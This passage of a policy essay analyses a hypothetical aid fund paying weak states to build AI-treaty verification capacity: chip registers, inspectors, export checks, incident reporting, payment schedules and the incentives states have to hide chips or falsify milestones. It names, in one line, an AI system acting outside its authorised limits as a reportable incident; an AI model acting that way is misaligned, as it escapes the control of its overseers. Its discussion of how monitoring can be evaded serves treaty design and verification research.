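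Electricity use helps explain the difference. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. At that rate, 10,000 chips need about 13 megawatts before cooling, which a grid operator would notice. Sixteen chips need only about 20 kilowatts, which looks like the demand of a small business.

A government's own register therefore matters most for intermediate sites. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach this limit. If larger groups of chips worked equally efficiently, 100 would take about four months and 1,000 about 12 days. So a group of chips that foreign intelligence services might miss could complete a forbidden training run in under two weeks. Local authorities have a better chance of finding such a group, because they can question the technicians who build data centres,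 examine sales records and require owners to report.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory that AI chips need. Monitors could track chips from these factories and compare a country's imports with the manufacturers' sales. Chips from China's growing domestic industry would need separate arrangements, and this method would not find chips that smugglers had already moved.

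Checking what a chip is doing is harder. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors on site, because current remote monitoring technology probably has weaknesses that a chip's owner could exploit. They cite an estimate that monitoring devices secure enough to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. The estimate was already over a year old when they wrote, and they knew of no significant progress since. Fitting the devices to chips already in use could take another one to two years.

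In some cases, inspectors can use the simpler method of checking that the cables between a site's chips are slow. With the algorithms of 2025, training an AI system required much faster connections between chips than running one did, so slow cables could keep a site from training large models. But checking the cables does not show whether an existing system is doing forbidden research.

An AI compliance fund that opens in the next few years should therefore pay mainly for tracking where chips are. If a milestone required proof of what every chip was computing, governments would often miss it, however hard they tried, because the technology would not be ready.

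The agreement might also have to update its milestones. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to look for sites a third as large each year to provide the same protection. A register covering all sites above 10,000 chips would have to cover those above about 1,100 after two years. Intelligence services can probably find sites of the original size but may miss the smaller ones. The draft tries to stop this decline in required computation by restricting research. Under a weaker agreement, a recipient could reach its original milestone while the register became less useful.

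### Six capacities and five tests

A willing but weak state would need at least six things: a law, a staffed regulator, a register of large data centres and AI chips, trained inspectors, a licensing system for exports, and a way to report incidents. Donors could judge a milestone for each by five tests:

- Can outsiders observe the result, or must they take the government's word for it?
- Does the result depend on the government's effort more than on luck or other countries?
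- Can the government stage it for the occasion?
- How soon does the result show?
- Does it measure compliance or only activity?

The table applies these tests to one candidate milestone for each capacity. The judgements are rough because nobody has yet tried these milestones under an AI agreement.

| Capacity | Candidate milestone | Observable? | Depends on effort? | Can be staged? | How soon? | Measures |
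|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Law in force that lets a named agency enter data centres, demand records and issue fines | Yes | Mostly | Easily | One to two years | Activity |
| Staffed regulator | Agreed posts filled and paid for 12 months | Partly, through payrolls and interviews | Mostly | With some trouble | Over a year | Activity |
| Register | Entries match exporters' records, electricity use and a random count | Yes for large sites, less so for small ones | Largely | With difficulty | Months for large sites | Mostly compliance |
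| Trained inspectors | Inspectors chosen by lot find errors planted at a test site | Yes | Largely | With difficulty | About a year | Skill |
| Export licensing | Importing countries confirm that licensed chips arrived | Yes | Partly | With difficulty | About a year | Compliance by legal traders |
| Incident reporting | The government had already reported incidents that outsiders discover independently | Only when incidents come to light | Partly | With difficulty | Unpredictable | Compliance |

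No milestone passes all five tests. The results that show soonest and are easiest to observe tend to be the easiest to stage. A fund that insisted on perfect measures would have nothing to pay for, but a fund can still avoid treating weak milestones as strong ones.

### Paying for a law or for an accurate register

Passing a law is a weak milestone because a government that does not intend to enforce it can pass it too. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all recipient governments intend to comply, and 90 per cent of these pass the law on time, as do 70 per cent of the others. When a government passes the law on time, donors should raise their estimate of the chance that it intends to comply from 50 per cent to only 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56 per cent.

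Suppose half of governments intend to comply, and 80 per cent of those produce an accurate register, but only 10 per cent of the others do. After seeing an accurate register, donors should put the chance that the government intends to comply at 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent. The register is stronger evidence even though some governments that intend to comply fail to produce it.

The law is still necessary because, without it, a regulator may have no right to enter a building or demand a company's purchase records. The fund can make the law a condition of entry and pay for legal drafting, while keeping most of its reward for results. Donors should also check the law's text, since many ozone licensing systems did not explicitly require the export licences that the treaty made mandatory.

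The register needs careful checking. Suppose exporters' records show that a country has received 4,000 AI chips. Its register lists 3,500 of them at declared sites, sales records trace another 200 to owners below the threshold, and inspectors have certified that 100 were destroyed. That leaves 200 chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Some may be in transit, and a customs officer may have recorded others twice.

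The permitted gap should be a number of chips rather than a percentage. At the speed calculated above, 200 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about two months. In a country with 100,000 chips, a gap of 5 per cent would be 5,000 chips, which could complete the run in less than three days.

A perfect match would not prove that a ministry had visited any buildings either, because it could have copied the exporters' records into its register. Some parties to the Montreal Protocol may similarly have reported their import quotas as actual imports.

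To check for missing chips, inspectors can choose chips at random from the register and look for their serial numbers. If 10 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a random check of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Inspectors must choose the chips themselves and give little notice, because otherwise the owner could borrow some from another site.

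A random check can show that listed chips are missing, but it can't find chips that nobody listed. Auditors had the same difficulty with undeclared CFC-11 plants. Electricity use can help reveal unlisted chips. A site that lists 2,000 H100s should need about 2.5 megawatts for them, so if it uses 8 megawatts, the operator should explain the difference. The site may simply have many ordinary servers, which is one reason the draft asks governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites would have to uncover some of the chips that these checks miss.

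A government that tries hard may also fail because smugglers are skilful. The fund should therefore treat a gap that the government finds, reports and investigates differently from one that outsiders discover. If both cost the government the same amount, it gains by hiding what it finds. But an explanation alone should not be enough, because governments would soon learn to supply one. Donors could ask for evidence of an investigation, such as shipping documents that trace the missing chips to a buyer.

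### Regulators and inspectors

The usual measure of capacity is the number of officials trained. The UN report praises a German course for policymakers, saying that over 87 per cent of its graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. This figure is hard to interpret, because one official can't implement a national strategy alone, and a government that sends officials on such a course may already have been preparing one. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, also warns that training numbers are only a partial measure of capacity.

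Counting the staff still in their jobs a year later is a better measure, because it shows whether the government kept paying them. A ministry could transfer clerks into the new agency to inflate the count, so donors would need to interview some of the staff and compare payrolls over time. AI specialists can often earn more at companies or abroad, so the measure can also be unfair to a government that loses them despite paying as much as it can afford. Donors could pay part of the salaries during the first years, with the state budget taking over a growing share.

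Donors can test inspectors' skill directly. An international team could prepare a site where the records contain known errors, such as ten chips with false serial numbers and a cable connecting two supposedly separate groups, and give inspectors a day to find them. Choosing the inspectors by lot would keep the government from always sending its best people.

A test site measures inspectors' ability, but those who pass may still have orders not to inspect, so the fund would also need evidence from real inspections. An international team could repeat the count at some sites soon after the national inspectors visit. Matching counts would be evidence of the inspectors' skill and honesty, and the recount would also check the register.

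International inspectors could instead do the whole job themselves. This would be faster and might cost less in a country with only two or three data centres. But they would need someone with local legal powers to find small sites, and a country that relied entirely on foreign inspectors would have little capacity of its own when the aid ended.

### Exports and incidents

Few weak states make AI chips, so their export controls would mainly cover chips passing through to other countries. The later draft would require governments to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, and an international body would have to approve the transfer. This would create records in two countries. If the exporter reports shipping 500 chips and the importing country records only 450, inspectors can start by asking about the missing 50.

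A milestone based on these matches is hard for a government to fake without its trading partner's help. But the government only partly controls whether it meets the milestone, because the importing country may keep poor records. The milestone also covers only traders who applied for a licence, since smuggled chips appear in neither country's figures. The number of licences issued would be a worse measure, because an office can approve applications quickly without checking the buyer.

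Incident reporting is the hardest of the six to reward. An incident might be an illegal training run, the theft of an AI model or a system that acts outside its authorised limits. A rise in reports can mean that reporting has improved or that more has gone wrong. If a fund pays for each report, it will receive many trivial ones, much as Gavi's payments encouraged governments to report more vaccinations. If it pays governments for having few incidents, they will leave incidents unreported.

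Donors could instead look at incidents they learned about from companies, journalists or other governments, and check what proportion the government had already reported. But a small country might have one such incident in five years, or none, which is too few to judge by. In the meantime, the fund could run announced drills, in which a data centre operator sends a test report and observers time how long it takes to reach the international body. A drill tests only whether the procedure works, because operators risk nothing by reporting a fictional incident.

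Real reports can harm the party that makes them. Under the draft agreements, a party that discovers an illegal training run must report and stop it, but the report may reveal that the party's controls failed. If the fund withheld money because of the report, it would be punishing the reporting it is meant to encourage. A government should keep its payment when it reports an incident promptly and stops it. If it conceals the incident, it should lose more than it would have lost for the incident itself.

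### Countries with no large data centres

Many potential recipients would have almost nothing to put in a register. Camelli and de Mooij cite a 2025 report by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which found that more than 150 countries had no AI computing hub. Such a country could meet the milestone with an empty register, even without a working regulator. The other parties could check an empty register fairly easily by examining exporters' records and looking for signs of large construction projects.

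Paying each of these countries for a full inspectorate would make little sense. Until chips began to arrive, it might be enough to have a small office that handled import notices, and permission for international inspectors to enter at short notice. Chips could arrive quickly. Velasco and colleagues list Microsoft investments of $1.7 billion in Indonesia, $1.3 billion in Mexico and $300 million in South Africa.

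The fund would then have to expand its help without rewarding growth itself. If it paid a fixed amount for each registered chip, the payment might exceed the cost of monitoring, and a government could profit by attracting more chips. Large sites are probably cheaper to inspect per chip than small ones, which would increase the overpayment. Paying the actual cost of inspections, and charging commercial data centres a fee towards it, would remove this incentive.

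## A worked payment schedule for AI capacity aid, and the objections to it

An AI compliance fund would need several safeguards, because each deals with a different problem. The schedule below is hypothetical and untested. It is for a country with a few data centres and a new regulator, and it pays at most 21 units of money over three years.

| When | Payment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 6 | None on results, though the government must account for its spending |
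| Month 12 | 5 | The register of large data centres matches exporters' records and electricity use |
| Month 24 | 5 | The regulator has kept its agreed posts filled for a year, and inspectors chosen by lot find planted errors at a test site |
| Month 36 | 5 | The register also covers smaller sites and passes an unannounced count |

The start-up money pays for legal drafting, salaries and equipment, because a government without staff can't earn a results payment however hard it tries.

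The three tranches deal with hidden effort. At 5 each, they would be too small for the government in the earlier example, which needed to receive 7.5 more for success than for failure. The start-up money therefore has to make the milestones easier to reach. A government can claim a tranche as soon as it reaches the milestone, even if it did so before the fund opened, so it gains nothing by waiting. However, the fund will pay some governments that would have acted anyway.

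A cut-off date keeps countries from attracting data centres in order to claim more aid. The fund pays to inspect only sites that existed before negotiations on it began. The government must register newer sites too, but their owners pay for the inspections.

An outside verifier, paid from the fund's general budget, checks each milestone. The tranche stays in a separate account until the verifier certifies the result, so withholding it doesn't depend on donors being willing to refuse payment. Any money a country fails to earn goes to other recipients or to a later attempt, so donors don't save money when a country misses a milestone.

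The cure period protects governments from bad luck. A government that reports its own failure gets six more months, and receives 4 instead of 5 if it then succeeds. The reduction gives it a reason to be on time.

Two problems remain. The schedule pays every country the same amount for the same milestone, so it overpays those with low costs. It also does nothing about a country that holds out for better terms before joining.

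All three milestones concern staff and the location of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets two further goals: verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and that safety evaluation results are authentic. The schedule leaves these out because verifying them would require a new regulator to use technology that is not ready.

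### When a false claim pays

Paying for milestones gives a government that has missed one a reason to lie. Let R be the tranche it is claiming, P the future money it would lose if caught, and d the chance that the verifier catches it before paying. Suppose for now that it has no hope of using the cure period. If it admits the failure, it gets nothing now but keeps P. If it lies, it has a chance of 1 − d of getting R and keeping P, and otherwise gets neither. Lying pays if

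(1 − d)(R + P) > P,

which reduces to d < R/(R + P).

At the first tranche, R is 5 and P is 10, so a government gains by lying if the chance of detection is below 1/3. At the second, P falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 1/2. At the third, P is zero and the threshold is 1, so the government gains by lying unless it is certain to be caught, because it has no future money to lose.

These thresholds determine how many chips the verifier must check. Suppose a government claims that its register is accurate although 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing. A random check of 30 chips would find a missing one only about 26 per cent of the time, which is too low even for the first tranche. To deter the lie, the verifier would need to check 41 chips at the first tranche, 69 at the second and nearly every chip on the register at the third.

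Random checks don't detect undeclared sites, so the verifier needs other evidence to find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology in or around the chips, which determined states could probably evade until research has advanced much further. The other three are national intelligence, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. These need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they work. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a lie, together they would have a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³), enough for the first two tranches. But they would not be fully independent, since a government that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

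The formula overstates deterrence for weak governments, which have less to lose by lying about a milestone because they are less likely to earn the later tranches. If a government sees only an even chance of earning each later tranche, P is worth 5 to it instead of 10 when it claims the first, and its threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Paying before the check would increase the incentive to lie. If the verifier discovers the lie only after the government has spent the tranche, the government keeps R either way and risks only P. It then gains by lying if d is below R/P, which is 1/2 at the first tranche and 1 at the second.

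The cure period reduces the incentive to lie because a government that admits a failure can still be paid. Suppose it has a 75 per cent chance of fixing the failure and receiving 4, which is worth 3 on average. Lying then brings in more than admitting the failure only if (1 − d)(5 + P) is more than 3 + P, so the thresholds fall to about 13 per cent, 20 per cent and 40 per cent. Even the last tranche has some protection, but only if the government can still reach the milestone.

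### Protecting the last payment

The fund could keep some money back and release it two years later if the register is still accurate. Suppose it pays three tranches of 4 and a retained sum of 3. The threshold for the third tranche falls from 1 to 4/7, or 57 per cent, because the government now has 3 to lose. But the retained sum is now the last payment, so no later payment protects it. A smaller retained sum would leave less money unprotected but would also protect the third tranche less. If the fund kept back only 1 from the third tranche, the threshold for the remaining 4 would be 80 per cent.

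A duty to repay earlier tranches would also increase what a government stands to lose. If a false third claim meant repaying the first two tranches, P would be 10 and the threshold would return to 1/3. But the fund cannot force a government to repay. If the government sees only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, P falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 2/3. An honest government may also fear that a verifier's mistake would make it return money it has already spent on salaries. The fund should therefore require repayment only for proven deceit, and it could collect by reducing the country's other grants.

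Continuing benefits avoid the problem because they have no last instalment. Suppose a country in good standing gets access to chips or AI services worth 2 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, this access is worth 20 today if it continues indefinitely. The threshold for the third tranche is then 5/25, or 20 per cent. If the country thinks there is only an even chance that the access will last, the access is worth 10 and the threshold is 5/15, or about 33 per cent.

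Only benefits that a country can't easily get elsewhere count towards P. Dennis, Manning and colleagues point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that markets may spread AI's benefits anyway, and that the best-known chatbots are already available in most countries. Threatening to withdraw a service that a ministry can buy on the open market would deter little. Large quantities of advanced chips are harder to replace, especially if the treaty restricts their sale.

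### What security agreements show about staged payments

The interim nuclear deal that six powers reached with Iran in November 2013 used a similar schedule. The powers agreed to release $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in eight instalments between February and July 2014, according to the White House statement in USIP's *White House* (2014). Two instalments of $450 million depended on Iran diluting set amounts of enriched uranium. The last $550 million was due on day 180, once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed that Iran had met all its commitments. The IAEA alone verified the nuclear measures, and its inspectors could visit the main enrichment sites daily.

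The Arms Control Association lists every Iranian step as completed or complied with, and all eight instalments as released, though Iran reportedly had difficulty moving some of the money to its banks. The parties extended the deal beyond day 180, and Iran received another $2.8 billion by November 2014 and then $700 million a month until June 2015.

Iran had far more to lose than the next instalment. About $100 billion of its foreign reserves remained blocked or restricted when the deal took effect. If it valued the prospect of a wider settlement at only $10 billion, its threshold for a false claim on the $550 million was about 5 per cent. That prospect probably did more to discourage cheating than the division into instalments.

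The precedent is weaker for capacity aid because Iran already had the skills and institutions to do what it had promised, and the inspectors were measuring uranium at a few known sites. The money also belonged to Iran, so the six powers did not have to take it from their aid budgets or spend it before the end of the year.

The later history shows how donors can weaken their own conditions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States withdrew in 2018 from the full agreement that followed. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran at first continued to comply, but it reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. A continuing benefit deters cheating only while the recipient believes that complying will preserve it.

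Other security agreements offer continuing help in return for inspections. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supports peaceful chemistry and trains specialists. Wasil and colleagues regard such benefits as a reason for states to join or stay, which is a more modest claim than saying the benefits prevent violations. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 but kept using the weapons. The OPCW did not suspend Syria's rights and privileges until 2021, and losing them can't have mattered much to a government fighting for survival.

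### Three governments under the schedule

The first government is willing but weak. Suppose that after receiving the start-up money it has an 80 per cent chance of reaching each milestone on time, and so about an even chance of missing at least one. If a single failure ended the programme, the government would earn 9.8 of the possible 15 on average. If each failure cost it only that tranche, it would earn 12. With the cure period and a 75 per cent chance of correcting each failure, it would earn 13.8. The more forgiving terms are worth their cost here because the failures come from bad luck.

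The second government is able but stalling. The money and political trouble of reaching each milestone add up to 4 for it, and six months' delay is worth 2 to it because a local company wants to avoid inspection. If it is on time, it gains 5 − 4 = 1. If it waits for the cure period, it gains 4 − 4 + 2 = 2, so it will be late every time. The fund could limit the stalling by allowing only one cure in the three years, but this would occasionally hurt the weak government, which has about a 10 per cent chance of missing two or more milestones.

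If reaching a milestone costs the second government much more than 5, it will take the start-up money and do nothing else. The fund loses 6 but discovers this within 18 months. The fund can make this strategy less attractive by supplying equipment and training instead of cash, since these are hard to divert to another ministry.

The third government has hidden 1,000 advanced chips and wants to use them for a forbidden training run. It can still fill the regulator's posts, train good inspectors and register every other site accurately, so it might collect all 21. Suppose the hidden project is worth 100 to it, and that if detected it would lose the project and the 15 in tranches. Concealment is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 100/115, or 87 per cent. Doubling the tranches would lower that threshold only to 77 per cent. The fund would do better to spend the extra money on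 finding hidden sites.

Past concealment suggests that such a high chance of detection is unrealistic for any one payment date. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme began in 1973 and employed more than 50,000 people, but according to Wasil and colleagues it was discovered only after a scientist defected in 1989. The treaty it violated had no inspections. Iran was subject to inspections, but an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. A hidden data centre would need far fewer people than the Soviet programme, so fewer could reveal it.

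The fund still has some use against the third government. A register that matches import records makes missing chips easier to notice, and a trained inspector might report what she knows. But paying the government also helps it look compliant. The fund should not treat a certified milestone as proof that the country is obeying the whole treaty.

### Rules that change during the grant

AI changes quickly enough that a milestone agreed at the start of the three-year schedule could be out of date by the end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports one proposal to review the limit on training computation at least once a year and another to revise such limits as often as every couple of months. The second could mean 18 revisions during the schedule. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design,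 used in most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft would let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval.

Frequent changes to the chip limit could be unfair to a weak government. Suppose it has registered every site with more than 16 H100 chips, and two months before the final test the parties lower the limit to 5. It would fail despite having done everything it agreed to do. The fund could test the register against the limit that applied a year earlier and pay separately for finding the smaller sites. The legal duty would still change immediately, and international inspectors would have to help find the smaller sites in the meantime.

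Much of what the fund buys would keep its value through these changes. A regulator with the right to enter a building can look for 5 chips instead of 16, though it will need more staff. But if AI training became so efficient that ordinary consumer computers were dangerous, Scher and colleagues think monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. In that case a better payment schedule would not help.

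### Harm that nobody can reverse

An ozone fund could tolerate some failures. Illegal CFC-11 production did real damage, but emissions fell again after scientists exposed it. The strictest AI treaties rest on the premise that a single dangerous system could do permanent harm. If that is right, withholding 5 units afterwards would achieve nothing.

How much a fund can accomplish depends on whether a single violation is enough to cause disaster. Suppose aid raises the chance of compliance from 80 to 95 per cent in each of 20 countries, and their results are independent. For ozone, this is a large success, because the damage depends mostly on average compliance. But the chance that all 20 comply rises only from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent, so if one violation is enough, disaster is still more likely than not.

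Donors can respond by moving the conditions earlier. A country could receive large numbers of chips only after its regulator was working and inspectors had access to the site, so that the fund paid for these safeguards before the risk arose. Scher and colleagues also suggest placing monitored sites where inspectors can reach them within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. This might leave time to stop a forbidden run, which could take about 12 days on 1,000 chips.

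Chips already in a country are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that allowing AI chips to exist leaves little time to react if a state openly breaks the treaty. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning to a decade or more, but would also end many harmless uses. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so even their full set of checks might not cover a shorter run on 1,000 chips. For these cases, the parties need on-site inspectors and a way to shut the chips down, whether or not the country receives aid.

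### Computing power as aid

Aid can also increase the danger directly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that, without safeguards, computers shared for safety research could also be used to develop deliberately harmful systems. Dennis and colleagues add that wider access to dangerous capabilities, or a more intense race between countries, could make the world less safe.

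The objection has little force against the schedule's four payments, which buy salaries, training and inspections. It is much stronger against continuing access to chips, the best remedy for the weak last payment. The threat of losing access deters cheating only if the chips are valuable, and the most valuable chips are also the most useful for a forbidden training run.

Donors could offer access to AI systems that run on computers outside the recipient country, so they could watch for misuse and end the access without recovering any hardware. People could still misuse the systems, but the country would not gain the means to train its own. Shared infrastructure for testing AI systems may be another relatively safe form of aid. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* distinguishes it from sharing new testing methods, which might show a rival how to get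 more out of its own systems.

Hosted services also make the recipient depend on the host, and Dennis and colleagues note that some countries want AI resources precisely to avoid such dependence. If these countries insist on chips, donors should deliver them in small batches to monitored sites and release each new batch only after an accurate count of the last one.

### Great powers and the price of cheating

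The richest AI powers don't need the money, so donors can't bind them by threatening to withhold it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of monitoring hardware for AI chips, model two powers that have agreed to restrain AI development. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w the chance that the first to cheat wins. Cheating doesn't pay if

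W(1 − c)w < 1.

With W at 1.5 and c at 0.1, this holds as long as w is below 0.74.

A grant would hardly affect this result. Suppose mutual compliance is worth just one year's output of a $20 trillion economy. A conditional grant of $1 billion would raise the right-hand side from 1 to 1.00005, and the limit on w from 0.7407 to 0.7408. Fast detection would have a much larger effect, because a rival that learns of cheating early can respond before it falls far behind. Aarne and Petrie think this would keep w close to 0.5.

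The conclusion is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If W is 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on w falls to 0.56. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe, which may understate how tempting cheating is in practice.

Great powers have accepted inspections in return for the right to inspect each other. The START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons, allowed each side to visit the other's facilities. But Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. A compliance grant probably would not have changed that decision. Money might still help in small ways, for example by paying for jointly designed monitoring equipment, but this would solve a technical problem rather than a lack of will.

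### Who controls the conditions

Recipients may see the schedule as a way for leading AI states to govern them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to push weaker ones to adopt policies against their own interests. They add that people who value self-determination may see this as a drawback, while those pursuing a leading state's strategic goals may see it as an advantage.

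Recipients have reason to worry about the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it would give the United States and China each a veto over the technical body's decisions. The drafters argue that this reflects where power over AI lies and keeps decisions fast. Older agreements share power more widely. The IAEA's board has 35 seats, with 13 reserved for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election, while the OPCW's council guarantees seats to each region.

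A fund can have a different board from the treaty it serves. Recipients could hold half the seats, as they do in the Multilateral Fund, and help choose the milestones and appoint the verifier. The verifier would decide on each tranche without a board vote, so neither donors nor recipients could protect a friend or punish an opponent. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional AI safety institutes to help states that lack their own. These institutes might provide verifiers whom recipients trust more than American or Chinese ones.

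The fund's conditions should also cover only duties in the treaty. A donor that withheld a tranche because of how the recipient voted at the United Nations, or which country's chips it bought, would confirm the suspicion. Leading states could make the conditions easier to accept by letting the same verifier count chips in their own data centres.

These rules would answer only part of the objection. The fund can make the aid fair, but the underlying bargain could still be unequal, because a poor country might have had little say in the treaty and might lose access to chips if it refused the aid.

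### Where a fund is the wrong tool

A compliance fund suits duties that a willing government can't yet afford and an outsider can check, such as keeping a register or training inspectors. It is a poor way to influence the United States, China or any other state that can pay for its own compliance and expects a large gain from cheating. It is equally unsuited to a government that is already hiding a violation. To deal with that, the parties need intelligence, short-notice inspections and penalties unrelated to aid.

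The fund should also not pay governments for refraining from forbidden training runs. The payments would have to rise with the value of cheating, and a country could increase its claim by building the capacity to cheat. Countries would then be inflating their baselines with dangerous computers instead of refrigerants. If a country has to be persuaded to join, donors can negotiate a separate payment or offer access to markets, and keep the fund for the costs of carrying out the treaty.

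Bans on research are also a poor fit for payments tied to a yearly score. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, none of which produces a reliable score. A fund that paid a ministry for reporting no illegal research would give it a reason not to look for any. The fund could instead pay for a protected channel through which researchers report violations.
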